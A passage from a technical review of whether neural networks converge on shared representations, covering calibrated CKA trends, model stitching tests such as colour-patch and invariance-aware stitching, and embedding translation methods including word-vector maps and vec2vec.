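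Suppose a small model's best layer has a CKA of 0.50 with a vision model, and a larger model's best layer has 0.55. Chance would give 0.10 at both of these layers, but it would give 0.20 at another layer of the small model and 0.40 at another layer of the larger one. If we use those higher values as the thresholds, the small model's calibrated score is 0.30/0.80, or about 0.38, and the larger model's is 0.15/0.60, or 0.25. The larger model then looks less similar to the vision model, even though its best layer has a higher CKA and the same chance level.

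Shi and colleagues found something like this in three of the four model families they tested. The trend in the table is the rank correlation between a language model's size and its highest CKA, averaged over the vision models.

| Family | Parameters | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
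| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In Pythia, the real score grew faster with model size than the threshold did, so the trend survived. The trends for neighbour overlap and debiased CKA changed by at most 0.06 in any family, as expected, because their chance levels are the same at every layer. When Shi and colleagues chose either the middle or the last layer in advance, the CKA trend kept its sign after calibration in all four families. The trend could therefore have disappeared in the study by Gröger and colleagues because of the procedure rather than the models.

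This doesn't establish global convergence. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA trends each rest on three model sizes, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. Shi and colleagues also predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would survive if they calibrated each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum, but it still reversed, to −0.88, so a threshold from the wrong layer can't be the only cause of the reversal.

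Shi and colleagues also tested whether the trend depends on how the vectors are prepared. Huh and colleagues clip extreme values before comparing vectors. With clipping, the middle layers of BLOOMZ models grew more similar to vision models with size, with a trend of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap after subtracting chance. When Shi and colleagues only scaled the vectors to equal length, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92, so similarity fell with size. Even the trend in neighbour overlap, which held up after calibration, can therefore reverse depending on whether extreme values are clipped.

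#### The size of the collection

Shi and colleagues agree with much of what Koepke and colleagues found about the collapse in large collections but describe it differently. A fixed number of neighbours covers a shorter distance as the collection grows, so comparing those neighbours tests finer agreement. In their own experiment, the typical ten-neighbour overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the collection grew from 256 pictures to 16,384. The overlap hardly changed when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection.

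They also measured how much the overlap falls each time the collection doubles. It drops by about 33% for a vision model and a language model, 14% for two vision models, and less than 1% for two copies of a small Pythia model trained from different random starts. Pure chance would halve it. A larger collection makes a fixed number of neighbours a harder test, but that doesn't explain why the overlap holds up for some pairs and not others. This difference supports Koepke and colleagues' view that vision and language models organise fine detail differently.

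#### Trees made mostly of neighbours

The reply to You and colleagues relies on the fact that a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. If a tree did not link dog to its nearest neighbour, cat, adding that link would create a loop. Removing dog's other link in the loop, which is longer, would then give a shorter tree. In the animal example, all three links in the tree join an input to its nearest neighbour.

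In pairs of real vision and language models, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that the two trees shared. Comparing the trees is therefore mostly a neighbour test with k = 1, so its close correlation with neighbour overlap is much less surprising. The other 12% or so of shared links carry the information about global structure. Shi and colleagues found more of these than chance would produce in at least 93% of pairs, but they couldn't establish that the number rises with model size.

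The networks differ in which pairs of inputs are further apart, and no rescaling of distances will correct that. If two networks ordered all distances the same way, and one only stretched the long distances more than the other, a single curve would convert one network's distances into the other's. But after a straight-line conversion, the best curve explained at most about 0.1% more of the mismatch.

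#### Training might matter more than size

Convergence on distances may depend less on size or data than on how the models are trained. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear networks to compress and reconstruct their inputs. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, distances didn't match closely in any of 48 pairs, regardless of the number of training examples. With weight decay, they matched reliably once there were at least 4,096 examples. This fits Braun and colleagues' result that small weights lead to a single kernel.

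The theory is less reliable for ordinary networks. It predicts that networks trained with two different contrastive objectives will have the same neighbours but different distances between items. This held in a small theoretical model, given enough data. But when Shi and colleagues trained image networks on 500,000 pictures, even the neighbours differed in all 64 pairs of networks.

### What the shared part contains

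In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) split the representations of 162 vision models into parts to find out what the models have in common, which a total score doesn't show. For each model, they made a table of similarities between 22,248 photographs of objects and broke it into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a weight of zero or more, so one might give high weights to animals and another to red things. They matched the dimensions of different models and scored each by how consistently it reappeared, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

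The most widely shared dimension scored 0.54. Repeated analyses of a single model typically scored 0.84, so even the best match between models was well short of what the method could detect. People who looked at the photographs with the highest weights could make sense of nearly all the widely shared dimensions, and 80% of these grouped objects at least partly by meaning. Among the dimensions specific to one or a few models, 78% had no pattern people could recognise.

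The unshared dimensions contributed as much to each model's similarity table as the shared ones did, so they shouldn't be dismissed as noise. A translation that kept only the shared dimensions would preserve much of what people can name but lose a large part of how the model arranges its inputs.

Mahner and colleagues also found no link between how widely a model's dimensions were shared and its size or its accuracy on ImageNet. This is evidence against a general trend towards agreement among vision models, but it is not decisive, because they averaged each model's agreement with all the others, including weak ones. That average could hide convergence among only the strongest models. Among 25 networks with the same design and training pictures, however, those trained to recognise objects or scenes had more widely shared dimensions than those trained on geometry or simple image processing.

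Two other studies suggest that models share broad concepts more than details. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) grouped captioned pictures into clusters and found that vision and language models agreed much better on how the centres of the clusters relate than on how the items within a cluster do. In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared directions instead of distances. They fitted a rotation between two models and checked whether, for example, the step from cat to dog pointed the same way in both. For concepts, each represented by the average of many examples, the mean cosine was 0.91 between language models, 0.73 between vision models and 0.49 between a vision model and a language model. For individual pictures and captions, the mean cosine between a vision model and a language model fell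 to about 0.30. Untrained networks scored close to zero.

Shang and colleagues take this as evidence that models converge on a shared reality, because the steps agreed better than the positions did. Part of that advantage comes from their method. They left each model's average vector in the positions, but subtracting one position from another removes it from the steps. They also gave every direction the same spread before fitting the rotation, so the match isn't purely a rotation of the original spaces. The scores for concepts are still good evidence of shared structure, but high agreement alone doesn't show that agreement grows with model size.

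### What would settle the question

None of the original positions is entirely right. Supporters of the Platonic hypothesis can still cite a trend in the nearest 1% of neighbours, but that trend does not show that models are converging on a whole representation. Gröger and colleagues were right that raw CKA is misleading. However, their calibrated scores do not show that global similarity has stopped growing, and the neighbourhoods they used to measure local similarity were not very local.

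Koepke et al. have good evidence that vision and language models differ in detail, but the levelling-off they saw in newer models may depend on poor captions. The study by You et al. still needs to show a trend in the tree links that don't join nearest neighbours. Shi et al. have shown that others' evidence against global convergence is inconclusive, but they have little evidence of their own that it occurs.

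A better test would use a score whose chance level doesn't depend on the model, at layers chosen in advance. Debiased CKA meets the first condition. With 1,024 inputs, shuffled pairs typically score within about 0.001 of zero, so even small changes would be detectable. Murphy and Brostow measured debiased CKA between 23 language models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. They compared the directions that make each of 1,456 words more likely, at layers of matching depth. In late layers, models from different families had an average score of 0.78, versus 0.002 when the words were shuffled. Similarity rose with size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off.

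That is a clear sign that language models share global structure, and some evidence that this similarity stopped growing in models far smaller than today's leading ones. But it concerns word directions rather than whole hidden states, and it doesn't compare language with vision.

To settle the question for vision and language, researchers would need to repeat the measurement with informative captions and with model families that come in many sizes, enlarging the vision and language models together. Koepke and colleagues varied the size of their vision model but left enlarging both together to future work. The result should also hold with and without clipping extreme values, since clipping alone reversed the trend in BLOOMZ. Because CKA is most sensitive to the broad layout of the representations, the test should also measure neighbour overlap at several scales, from the nearest 1% of points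 down to the nearest few among millions.

The similarity between models of the same modality should be the benchmark. If vision and language models approach that level at every distance as both grow, the Platonic hypothesis is right about the trend. If they approach it only for broad categories, translating "dog" will become easier as models grow, but translating the details that distinguish one dog from another may not.

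## Whether networks that can be stitched together use the same information

Stitching feeds one network's translated representations into the later layers of another and measures how well the combination performs. Unlike a similarity score, it tests whether the second network can use the translated representations. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced the technique to test whether image networks with entirely different weights capture the same visual information. Stitching can succeed even when the two networks rely on different cues, so good performance doesn't prove that they use the same information. Recent work has looked for versions of the test without this weakness.

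### How to stitch two networks

In a stitched network, the sender supplies the first part and the receiver supplies the last. Building and testing one takes five steps.

1. Cut both trained networks at a chosen layer. Keep the sender's layers up to the cut and the receiver's layers after it.
2. Freeze both parts, so that their weights can't change.
3. Put a small stitching layer between them. In image networks, this is usually an affine map that acts separately at each position in the picture. In transformers, the same affine map acts on every token.
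4. Train only the stitching layer.
5. Test the combined network on new inputs and compare its score with that of the intact receiver.

For an input x, a stitched network computes g(s(f(x))), where f is the sender's first part, s is the stitching layer and g is the receiver's last part. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) call the increase in the stitched network's error over that of the intact receiver the stitching penalty. If the stitched network gets 10% of test photographs wrong and the intact receiver gets 8% wrong, the penalty is 2 percentage points.

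The test needs a stitching layer, and that layer has to be simple. When Lenc and Vedaldi joined two networks directly, the combined network misclassified more than 99% of photographs, because the two parts use different coordinates. But Bansal and colleagues found that retraining every layer after the cut can hide the difference between a trained sender and an untrained one.

Researchers also have to decide what the stitching layer should learn to produce. There are three common targets.

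- True labels: training rewards the stitched network for correct answers, whatever the receiver would have said.
- The receiver's outputs: training rewards the stitched network for giving the same probabilities as the intact receiver, including its mistakes.
- The receiver's own activations: training brings the translated vector as close as possible to the vector that the receiver computes at the cut for the same input. This is called direct matching. It ignores the receiver's later layers, and ordinary least squares gives the best map without any gradual training.

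Csiszárik and colleagues found that the first two targets gave very similar results. They also found that training sometimes got stuck when the stitching layer started from random weights, and that starting from the direct match was more reliable. Many later experiments also start from the direct match.

### The results behind the optimistic reading

Lenc and Vedaldi used AlexNet, an image network from 2012, as the receiver. On its own, its top answer was wrong for 43% of test photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The senders had a similar design, but some had been trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs. Lenc and Vedaldi trained the stitching layers on ImageNet labels. The table shows the percentage of wrong top answers for a cut at each of the first five layers.

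| Sender's training data | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 43 | 46 | 46 | 46 | 50 |
| ImageNet and Places | 43 | 46 | 47 | 49 | 52 |
| Places | 43 | 47 | 50 | 54 | 65 |

The first two layers were almost interchangeable, whatever data the sending network was trained on. By the fifth layer, the scene network fitted much less well, though it still did far better than chance.

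Csiszárik and colleagues stitched together networks that had the same design and training data but started from different random weights. When they trained the stitch to match the receiver's outputs, a 20-layer network kept nearly all its accuracy on CIFAR10 at most layers, and 80% of it at the worst layer. They also tested Inception V1, a larger network, on CelebA, where the task is to judge 40 yes-or-no attributes of celebrities' faces. Stitching two networks trained on CelebA preserved at least 99.8% of the receiver's accuracy at each of nine layers. When the sender was trained on ImageNet instead, stitching preserved between 97.0% and 99.8%.

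The CelebA figures look better than they are, because always giving the most common answer for each attribute already achieves 87.6% of the receiver's accuracy. In the worst case, the ImageNet sender therefore preserved about three quarters of the receiver's advantage over that baseline, which is still a good result for a network never trained to judge faces.

Bansal and colleagues made the boldest claim, that all successful networks learn similar representations. They called this the "Anna Karenina" scenario, after the novel's line that all happy families are alike, and contrasted it with a "snowflakes" scenario, in which every training run produces its own incompatible representations. To test this, they trained pairs of networks on CIFAR10 from different random starts, using six designs that included a 164-layer network and a vision transformer. Stitching lowered accuracy by at most about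 3 percentage points at any layer. Stitching 50-layer networks trained on ImageNet photographs without labels into one trained with labels lowered it by at most about 5.

In a smaller version of the second experiment, on CIFAR10, CKA between the two kinds of network ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, yet the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. Bansal and colleagues argue that stitching is the better measure of similarity here, because a stitching layer can discard irrelevant noise that lowers CKA.

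They also found that a sender trained on 25,000 photographs improved a receiver trained on 10,000, and that wider networks improved narrower ones. They concluded that better networks learn better versions of the same representations.

A control experiment used an untrained network as the sender to check that the stitching layer wasn't solving the task by itself. The stitching penalty was high at later layers but low at early ones. Stitching at an early layer can therefore succeed even when the sender has learned nothing, so success there is poor evidence that two networks have learned the same thing.

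All these experiments used image networks. Researchers have also used affine maps to move probes and features between language models, as described in the section on hidden states.

### Layers that should not match

If stitching measures similarity, a layer should fit best at about the same depth in another network. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, tested this with 16 small image networks of 10 to 18 layers, all trained on CIFAR10. They stitched every network to every other, and to itself, at every combination of blocks. A block's output worked well when fed into the other network at the same relative depth, but also at every earlier depth. For example, vectors from near the end of one network could be fed into the second block of another and still give an accuracy of nearly 90%.

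One plausible explanation is that late layers retain the class of the photograph, which is all the stitching layer has to pass on. The other is that the stitching layer produces vectors unlike any the receiver normally computes, but which still trigger the right answer. Hernandez and colleagues call this hacking. They compared the stitched vectors with the receiver's own, and the differences weren't large or consistent enough to confirm it.

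Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested stitching as a similarity measure by stitching networks to themselves. Any sensible measure should rate a layer as most similar to itself. When trained on the true labels, stitching met this standard for only 64% of layers in an 18-layer image network and 24% in a small vision transformer.

They then trained a separate detector for each layer to distinguish its normal activations from those produced by unrelated images. The detectors easily distinguished most stitched vectors from normal ones, often with almost no errors. The main exceptions came from early layers stitched to themselves or to their counterparts in another network. Even when the stitching layer connected a layer to itself, and so initially changed nothing, training sometimes moved the vectors outside the normal range.

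The two explanations are compatible, since the sender may supply little more than the class, and the stitching layer may turn it into an unusual vector that the receiver happens to classify correctly. Results from Csiszárik and colleagues also suggest that receivers can classify unusual vectors correctly. They stitched a network to itself and trained the stitching layer to lower the CKA between the original and altered vectors while keeping the answers right. CKA fell below 0.7, and accuracy hardly changed.

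### Colour patches in a digit network

The experiments so far don't show which cues the networks used. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, controlled the cues by adding coloured backgrounds to MNIST's handwritten digits. Their receiver learned from digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, so it could identify a digit only by its shape. One sender learned to name the background colour and ignore the digit. Another learned from plain patches of colour with no digit.

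They trained and tested the stitching layer on images in which each digit always had the same colour, so that either cue gave the right answer. In stitching experiments, both networks can usually do the task and nobody knows which cue each one uses. On these images, the receiver alone was 97.8% accurate. With the sender that had only seen colour patches, the stitched network reached 99.9% at the earliest cut. The colour senders beat the receiver's score at every layer, so by the usual standard a colour network and a shape network were fully compatible.

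Smith and colleagues also trained and tested the stitching layer on plain colour patches, to rule out the possibility that the colour senders had passed on the digit's shape even though they did not need it. This time the receiver had learned from ordinary greyscale digits, on which it was 99.0% accurate. The stitching layer was trained to make the receiver answer "0" for one colour, "1" for another and so on. The stitched network was 100% accurate at every layer, although its input contained no digits.

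They also replaced the sender with random numbers. For each class they drew one random vector, then made thousands of copies with a little noise added. After stitching, the digit network classified these clusters as accurately as real digits. They also tested 1,000 clusters with a 50-layer ImageNet network. Accuracy was under 5% at the two earliest cuts, 97% at the third and 100% after that. That network's own accuracy on real photographs was 76%.

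In another equally unlikely pair, a network trained on ImageNet photographs sent its vectors to a network that had learned to identify ten birds from their songs. The stitched network sorted ten classes of photographs into the ten bird species with 88% accuracy, compared with the receiver's 78% on birdsong. But it beat that baseline only when the cut came just before the receiver's final classifier, which is itself linear. There, the stitching layer and the classifier amount to a linear probe on the photograph network, so the result provides almost no information about birdsong.

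The same experiments cast doubt on whether a negative penalty identifies the better representation. The colour-patch sender improved the digit receiver from 97.8% to 99.9%, but a digit sender also improved the colour-patch network, from 68.6% to 98.5%, and the two networks can't each be better than the other. Even stitching the digit network to itself raised its score to 99.5%. This is probably because the stitching layer learned from images in which colour revealed the answer, while the receiver had learned from images in which it didn't.

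### Why separable classes are enough

Linear algebra explains much of this. Suppose that the sender gives every input of class i nearly the same vector, mᵢ, and that the receiver assigns any vector close to tᵢ to class i. Put the ten vectors mᵢ side by side as the columns of a matrix A, and the ten vectors tᵢ as the columns of T. If the mᵢ are linearly independent, there is a matrix A⁺ for which A⁺A is the identity. Let M = TA⁺. Then

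MA = TA⁺A = T,

so this one linear map sends every mᵢ to its tᵢ. It makes no difference what the targets are or which class goes to which. An input that differs from its class mean by a small amount e lands at tᵢ + Me, and the receiver still gives the right answer as long as Me is small.

The first section gave the two-dimensional case, in which an affine map can send any three points in a plane to any three positions. Ten linearly independent vectors need only ten dimensions. The 18-layer network has at least 64 numbers at each position, and ten random vectors in a space that large are almost certain to be independent. High accuracy may therefore show only that the sender separates the classes.

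Several results from Smith and colleagues fit this explanation. They cut a digit-recognition network, stitched it back together, and trained the stitching layer with every label moved up by one, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. At later layers, the stitched network was as accurate on the shifted labels as the original had been on the true ones, but this doesn't show that the network represents 7 and 8 in the same way. They also spread out the random clusters so that the classes overlapped more, and accuracy fell from 99.7% to 96.0%, below the receiver's own 98%.

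The algebra gives a guarantee only near the end of the receiver. At earlier layers, the stitching layer applies the same map at every position, and a plain patch of colour produces nearly the same vector everywhere, so the map can't produce the outline of a 7. But it only has to produce a pattern that the receiver labels as a 7, even if that pattern looks nothing like a digit. The perfect scores show that such patterns exist at every layer the researchers tried, which fits the abnormal vectors that Balogh and Jelasity detected.

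The argument is weaker for tasks with very many possible answers. An affine map on d-dimensional vectors can send at most d + 1 points to arbitrary targets, and a language model's vocabulary is far larger than the dimension of its hidden states. A stitched language model that predicts text well must therefore preserve some of the arrangement of the hidden states, not just keep a few classes apart. The two networks could still get that arrangement from different cues.

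### How much the changed task matters

In the most striking of these tests, the stitching layer learned a task that the receiver had never been trained on. The 100% for colour patches and the 99.0% for digits come from different tests, and naming ten plain colours is much easier than reading handwriting. A defender of stitching could reasonably object that the method was never meant for teaching new tasks.

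The control that Bansal and colleagues proposed, stitching from an untrained sender, would also have revealed the problem. When Smith and colleagues put colour patches through an untrained sender, the stitched network again scored 100% at every layer, because the colours were easy to separate even before training. In the CIFAR10 experiments by Bansal and colleagues, however, untrained senders did badly at later layers, so the trained senders must have learned something there that the stitching layer needed.

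These objections limit what the colour-patch test proves, but successful stitching still doesn't show that two networks use the same information. The control shows that training made the classes separable, but not which cue the sender used to separate them. In the experiment with matching digits and colours, the receiver's task didn't change, and stitching still failed to distinguish a colour network from a shape network. Shape information might have leaked through the sender in that experiment, but the colour-patch test removed the leak and showed that the receiver doesn't need it. Smith and colleagues describe the stitching layer and receiver together as "a complex but fixed probe", which seems right when training rewards only correct answers.

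### Matching the receiver's own activations

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching because it penalises a stitching layer for producing vectors that the receiver would not have computed itself. With direct matching, every layer was most similar to itself in both designs. When direct matching gave high accuracy, the detectors also classified the stitched vectors as normal.

A harder test is to match layers between separately trained copies of the same network, as described in the section on similarity scores. The table shows how often each method picked the right layer.

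| Method | 18-layer image network | Small vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Stitching with true labels | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, judged by accuracy | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, judged by remaining distance | 93% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 96% | 35% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8% |

Direct matching was a clear improvement for the image network. For the transformer, no method worked well, and direct matching judged by accuracy was barely better than guessing.

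Balogh and Jelasity also used Ding and colleagues' kind of test for similarity scores, which checks whether differences in a score track differences in what a probe can read. For direct matching judged by accuracy, the rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.98 in all twelve combinations of test, dataset and design. Every other score they tried, including CKA and Procrustes distance, had a correlation of 0.63 or lower in at least one combination.

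The main drawback of direct matching is that it can fail when a usable translation exists, because it treats every direction of variation in the receiver's vectors as important, including those that the later layers ignore. At one layer in the CelebA experiment by Csiszárik and colleagues, direct matching from the ImageNet sender preserved only about half of the receiver's advantage over always giving the most common answer, while a stitching layer trained on the receiver's outputs preserved 87%. As Balogh and Jelasity point out, a stitching layer trained on the task has every chance to succeed, so if it fails, the networks are probably incompatible at that layer. It is still possible that a good map exists and training missed it.

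Direct matching also can't separate cues that always appear together. A map fitted only on images of wolves in snow can still turn one network's snow signal into the other's muzzle signal, and the translated vector will look normal and be close to the receiving network's own.

### Training on inputs the sender cannot tell apart

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) addresses this by changing the training images. The method relies on identically represented inputs, which are different images that the sender maps to almost the same vector.

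1. Take a training photograph and compute the sender's vector at the cut.
2. Start with an image of random noise and adjust its pixels, over 200 steps, until the sender's vector for it is nearly the same as for the photograph.
3. Train the stitching layer on this new image, using the receiver's response to the new image as the target.
4. Test the stitched network on ordinary photographs.

Suppose the sender recognises wolves by snow. The new image needs enough snow-like texture to produce the sender's "wolf in snow" vector, but no muzzle. A receiver that relies on muzzles won't respond to this image as it would to a wolf, so the stitching layer can't learn to turn snow into "wolf". The stitched network will then disagree with the receiver on real photographs. If both networks rely on muzzles, the new image must contain the muzzle pattern the sender responds to, and the receiver should respond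 to it too.

This doesn't work with true labels as the target. The new image and the photograph have the same label and produce almost the same vector in the sender, so the stitching layer would learn the same thing from either. The target has to come from the receiver. Athanasiadis and colleagues used three such targets: the receiver's outputs, its activations at the cut, and a new target made up of its activations at the cut and at the later layers up to the one before the output.

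They also replaced accuracy with a measure of how closely the receiver and the stitched network agree on each photograph. If p and q are the two networks' lists of probabilities, the agreement is p·q divided by the larger of p·p and q·q, which is 1 when the lists are identical.

For the main test, the researchers stitched four senders into one CIFAR10 network. The senders were the network itself, a copy trained from a different random start, a network trained mostly without labels, and a network trained on photographs with small coloured marks that revealed the class. The last sender did only slightly better than chance on unmarked photographs, so it relied almost entirely on the marks. For this sender, the researchers trained and tested the stitching layer on marked photographs, which contained the cue each network relied on.

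With ordinary training images, every target, including direct matching, gave high agreement at deep layers, even for the sender that relied on the marks. Matching the receiver's activations is therefore not enough by itself. With identically represented inputs, agreement for that sender quickly fell to chance as the cut moved deeper. It fell more gradually for the other senders, with the decline steepening from the first to the third, as expected.

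Another experiment revealed a different problem, that the stitching layer can use a cue neither network had learned. The sender had learned ten ImageNet classes and the receiver the ten CIFAR10 classes, both from photographs without coloured marks. When the images used to train the stitching layer had coloured marks that revealed the class, the stitched network came to depend on them. With all four targets, swapping the marks between classes in the test images reduced its agreement with the receiver. Identically represented inputs greatly reduced this effect whenever the target came from the receiver, often almost to zero.

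The method has its own limits. The new images begin as noise and may look nothing like photographs, so two networks might fail the test because they respond differently to images that neither would receive in use. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent measure of similarity to check the results against. They also tested only image classifiers. Stitching one large vision transformer to itself failed when the receiver's outputs were the target, even though leaving the vectors unchanged would have worked perfectly. No target was best for every design. In transformers, using the receiver's outputs generally gave the highest agreement but also allowed more use of cues that the networks hadn't learned.

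Passing the test is also stronger evidence of what the sender's layer contains than of how the sender uses it. A sender might record both muzzle and snow at the cut but base its own answer on the snow. An image with the same vector would then have to share both, so a muzzle-based receiver would respond correctly and the stitch would succeed. This is less likely at later layers, where the sender has had more chance to discard what it doesn't use. Swapping the sender and receiver also helps, because the muzzle-based network may have discarded the snow by the cut, in which case the stitch should fail in that direction.

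### Robust and ordinary networks

Changes too slight for a person to notice can make an ordinary image network give the wrong answer about a photograph. Robust networks learn to resist such changes by training on both altered and normal photographs. In the CIFAR10 experiments by Athanasiadis and colleagues, an alteration could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

This makes robust and ordinary networks a good test of stitching, because an ordinary network must be relying on something in the photographs that a tiny alteration can disturb. Earlier stitching experiments with true labels had nevertheless found the two kinds of network functionally similar. Athanasiadis and colleagues found much the same with ordinary training images. With direct matching and the fourth target, the transition from one network to the other was smooth for both normal and altered photographs.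 Training on the receiver's outputs failed only when the receiver was an ordinary network and the photographs were altered.

Tests with identically represented inputs showed clear differences between robust and ordinary networks, even on normal photographs. Two robust networks agreed with each other more than any other pair did, including two ordinary networks trained from different random starts. The same pattern held for other network designs and on a 100-class set of larger photographs. This suggests that ordinary networks differ in what they ignore, and that robust training makes networks more alike in this respect.

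This matters for the convergence debate because networks with different random starts may respond differently to unusual images even if the stitching penalties between them are as small as Bansal and colleagues found. Training methods that make networks robust may also make their representations easier to translate, though the evidence so far comes only from image classifiers.

### What a successful stitch lets us say

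If a stitching layer trained on labels or outputs succeeds, this shows that a simple map can extract enough from the sender's layer for the receiver to do the task on inputs like those tested. If an untrained sender fails at the same layer, this also shows that training put that information in a usable form. Neither result shows that the networks rely on the same cues, or that "wolf" means the same thing in both.

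Success with direct matching supports the stronger claim that the translated vectors resemble those the receiver would have computed for the same inputs. If the stitch also succeeds with identically represented inputs, the sender's layer probably retains the cues the receiver responds to. This is currently the best evidence from stitching that two networks use the same information rather than just achieve the same score.

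Even this doesn't identify the shared cue, since two networks that both recognise wolves by snow will pass every one of these tests.

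## How well maps between embedding spaces keep meaning

Tests of embedding translation compare each translated vector with the one the second model computes for the same text or image. This is stricter than testing a stitched network, which can give the right answer from a vector that the receiving network would never have computed. Researchers report three kinds of result, and a map can do well on one and fail on another. They measure the average cosine similarity between the two vectors, how often the right match is closest among many candidates, and how often someone can recover a specific fact from the translated vector.

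### Translating words between languages

The idea comes from work on word vectors, lists of a few hundred numbers that a small network learns for each word by predicting which words occur together. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, noticed that the vectors for the numbers one to five formed much the same pattern in English and Spanish. They took the 5,000 most frequent words in one language, looked up their translations with Google Translate, and fitted a single matrix to bring the words' vectors as close as possible to those of their translations. To translate a new word, they multiplied its vector by the matrix and found the nearest vector in the other language.

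On the next 1,000 words, the map found the exact dictionary translation 33% of the time from English to Spanish and 27% from English to Czech. With vectors trained on several billion words of news, the Spanish figure rose to 53%, and the right word was among the nearest five 75% of the time. The exact-match figures greatly understate the map's accuracy, because a synonym counted as a mistake. The distance to the nearest word also helped identify unreliable translations. When Mikolov and colleagues kept only the words whose mapped vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with some Spanish word, 54% of the test words remained and accuracy rose to 71%. But they had removed names and merged all numbers into a single token before training, so the results don't cover either.

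Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, managed without a dictionary. Their method has four steps.

1. Train a rotation against a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell rotated English vectors from Italian ones, and the training adjusts the rotation to make this harder.
2. Among the most frequent words, keep the pairs that are each other's nearest neighbours after the rotation.
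3. Use these pairs as a dictionary and calculate a Procrustes fit.
4. Look up translations with a corrected cosine. Some vectors, called hubs, lie close to a great many others and would come up too often as translations. The correction doubles the cosine between two words and subtracts each word's average cosine with its nearest neighbours in the other language.

Suppose "cat" has a cosine of 0.70 with a hub and 0.65 with the right word, "gatto", and the neighbour averages are 0.6 for the hub and 0.4 for "gatto". Doubling each cosine and subtracting the neighbour average gives 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8 for the hub and 1.3 − 0.4 = 0.9 for "gatto", so "gatto" ranks higher. The full score also subtracts the average for "cat", but that is the same for both and doesn't change the ranking.

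With vocabularies of 200,000 words, Conneau and colleagues' method reached 66.2% accuracy between English and Italian, compared with 63.7% for the best method that used a dictionary. The arrangement of the vectors alone was therefore enough to identify about two words in three. They also report good results for English with Russian and Chinese. But Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić found in 2018 that this kind of method can fail for distant languages, or when the two sets of vectors come from different kinds of text. Vectors for the same language can also be hard to match if different algorithms produced them, a problem that *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?* (2018) addresses.

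### Describing an input by its similarities

Moschella and colleagues proposed relative representations, a way to compare networks without fitting a map between them. Both networks process a shared set of inputs, called anchors. Within each network, any other input is then described by the list of cosines between its embedding and those of the anchors. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, compares the anchors to landmarks, since knowing how close a place is to enough landmarks tells us where it is. A rotation leaves every cosine unchanged, so two networks whose embeddings differ only by a rotation produce identical descriptions.

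If cat and car are the anchors in the animal example, dog is (0.8, −0.8) both in network A and in the version of B turned by 90 degrees, although dog's original vectors in the two networks had a cosine of 0. But wolf is also (0.8, −0.8), because cat and car lie on one line through the origin, and cosines with them don't capture differences at right angles to that line. If dog replaces car as an anchor, dog becomes (0.8, 1) and wolf becomes (0.8, 0.28). The anchors therefore have to span the differences that matter, and a researcher who doesn't know which differences matter can't be sure the anchors span them.

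Stretching is also a problem because it changes cosines. If network B's vectors are network A's with the second coordinate divided by ten, the cosine between dog and cat rises from 0.8 in A to 0.997 in B, so the two networks' descriptions no longer match. The anchors are also paired data, because we need to know which vector in each network belongs to which anchor.

### How vec2vec translates without pairs

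Word embeddings are fairly easy to match across languages, because most words in one language have a counterpart in another. Matching collections of text embeddings is harder, because the two collections may have no texts in common. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), encouraged by the Platonic hypothesis, took up this problem in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They imagine a thief who has stolen a database of embeddings without the original texts or the model that embedded them. The thief knows roughly what kind of texts they are and can run a different embedding model on other texts. If the thief can translate the stolen embeddings into that model's space, tools made for that model will work on them.

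The vec2vec system has an input adapter and an output adapter for each embedding model, all small trained networks. To translate an embedding from model A to model B, A's input adapter converts it into a shared space, a network common to all the models processes it there, and B's output adapter converts the result into B's space. Training combines four objectives.

- **Adversarial:** discriminators learn to tell translated embeddings from real ones, and A's vectors from B's in the shared space. The adapters and the common network learn to make both tasks harder.
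- **Reconstruction:** an embedding that goes into the shared space and back to its own model should come out unchanged.
- **Cycle:** an embedding translated from A to B and back again should also return to where it started.
- **Geometry:** the inner products between pairs of embeddings should stay consistent after translation.

For one pair of models, removing just the geometry objective, just the cycle objective or just the discriminators in the shared space reduced matching accuracy from 91% to zero.

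None of the four objectives compares a translation with the right answer. A map that swapped dog and wolf would leave every inner product unchanged and satisfy all four. Such mistakes should be rarer in large collections of text, but nothing in the training would reveal one.

### High cosines and correct matches

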